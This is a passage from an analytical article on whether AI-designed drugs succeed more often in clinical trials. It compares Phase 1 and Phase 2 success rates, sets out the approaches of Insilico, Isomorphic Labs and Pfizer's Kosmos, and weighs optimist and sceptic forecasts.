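Phase 1 mainly checks safety, so a sugar pill would pass it easily and then fail in Phase 2. Good Phase 1 results suggest that AI helps chemists make well-tolerated molecules, as *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues, but not that it helps them choose the right target.

The Phase 1 results may also have a simpler explanation. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises Bender and colleagues' argument that most AI companies have worked on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. IQVIA's figures fit this explanation, since the largest group of programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. However, familiar targets should also improve the odds in Phase 2, and neither count showed an improvement there.

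A higher Phase 1 rate is still worth having if the Phase 2 rate holds up. Suppose that companies put 100 candidates into trials and that 60% of those that reach Phase 3 succeed:

| | Usual rates | Phase 1 success rises from 50% to 75% | Phase 2 success rises from 40% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates entering Phase 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Candidates passing Phase 1 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Candidates passing Phase 2 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
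| Candidates passing Phase 3 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Phase 2 programmes per successful drug | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |

Either improvement produces six more drugs, but improving Phase 2 also cuts the number of Phase 2 programmes needed per success by a third. Improving only Phase 1 leaves that number unchanged and saves money only on Phase 1 trials, which are the cheapest. The available evidence points to an improvement in Phase 1, the less valuable of the two.

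IQVIA also found that success rates across the industry did not change from the previous year, and that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade. Trials took longer, partly because of slow enrolment, and companies waited longer between trials. So far, any benefit from AI is visible only among the small companies that use it most.

### What rivals report

Insilico has published more than Lilly about how efficiently it finds candidates. According to figures cited by IntuitionLabs, it nominated 20 preclinical candidates between 2021 and 2024, taking 12 to 18 months for each and making only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. That is at most a tenth of the number a productive Lilly team can test in a year. If Insilico's figures are typical, choosing the right 200 molecules to make matters more than scoring billions. However, the figures are Insilico's own, and a company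 can nominate candidates sooner by lowering its standards for them.

Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, focuses on predicting how molecules fit the three-dimensional structures of proteins. According to headlines in R&D World, its president, Max Jaderberg, says all drugs will be designed with AI, and the company was nearing a year-end target for its first trials. It therefore has no patient results to compare with Insilico's, even though its structure-prediction models are among the best in the world.

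Pfizer is taking a different approach with Kosmos, an "AI scientist" from Edison Scientific. Kosmos is mainly used to search the scientific literature and analyse data, not to design molecules. It runs for hours at a time, then writes up its findings, such as a possible cause of a disease. When Edison introduced Kosmos in 2025, outside scientists judged about 79% of the statements in its reports to be accurate. That is accurate enough to suggest ideas, but a research team would have to check each one before building a drug programme on it. Edison, which sells Kosmos, has published its own estimate of $99 million per programme, but Pfizer hasn't used Kosmos for long enough to test it on a finished drug.

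Isomorphic's approach should mostly produce better molecules, while Kosmos could help Pfizer choose better targets. Since most expensive failures seem to come from choosing the wrong target, Pfizer is working on the more valuable problem. It will also have to wait longer, until Phase 2 trials, to find out whether its approach works.

### Optimists, sceptics and the ten-year forecast

Optimists expect the improvement to spread from Phase 1 to the later phases. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary of the 2024 count for Boston Consulting Group, Jayanth argues that this is likely, because companies and universities are now investing in AI that helps them understand diseases and check targets. The chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik of the University of Toronto thinks rentosertib could become the first AI-conceived drug on the market.

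Sceptics answer that AI has improved the cheap part of the process. According to an article in ProMarket, trials and their failures account for most of the roughly $2.6 billion cost of a new drug, and AI has made almost no difference there. Some doubts come from inside Lilly. Ricks said in an October 2026 podcast that AI drug discovery still has a long way to go and that people may know only 10% of biology, according to DeepTech深科技's *礼来CEO：AI制药路还很长，人类可能只掌握10%的生物学知识* (2026). Fuchs told Intercontinental Exchange that the field has many companies selling "snake oil". Both men are still spending heavily on AI, so their disagreement with the sceptics is more about its future than its results so far.

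If Ricks is right about the 10%, companies will need new measurements to choose good targets, because better reasoning about published biology will not be enough. That is an argument for Fuchs's data factories, but also a reason to expect slow progress, because the most informative measurements come from patients.

In 2025 Fuchs estimated that AI able to generate, validate and advance drug candidates was about ten years away, not two or three. Progress in 2026 makes that estimate look too cautious for generating and validating candidates. When researchers replayed nine real drug projects with predictive models, AI agents reached the goals of six. GPT-5 planned tens of thousands of reactions in a robotic laboratory. Insilico's scientists, working with AI, already reach a candidate in about a year. By 2030, a system could plausibly go from a well-understood target to a candidate with people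 only approving the main steps. Synthesis and animal safety studies would probably take up most of the remaining time.

The same progress gives much less reason to expect that more of these candidates will work in patients. Researchers would need about 47 completed programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Phase 2 success from 40% to 60%, and the 2024 count had ten. Enough of the drugs now in trials may finish by about 2030 to show whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often across the industry. If Lilly's first AI-designed candidate reaches volunteers in 2027 or 2028, its Phase 2 results would also come around 2030.
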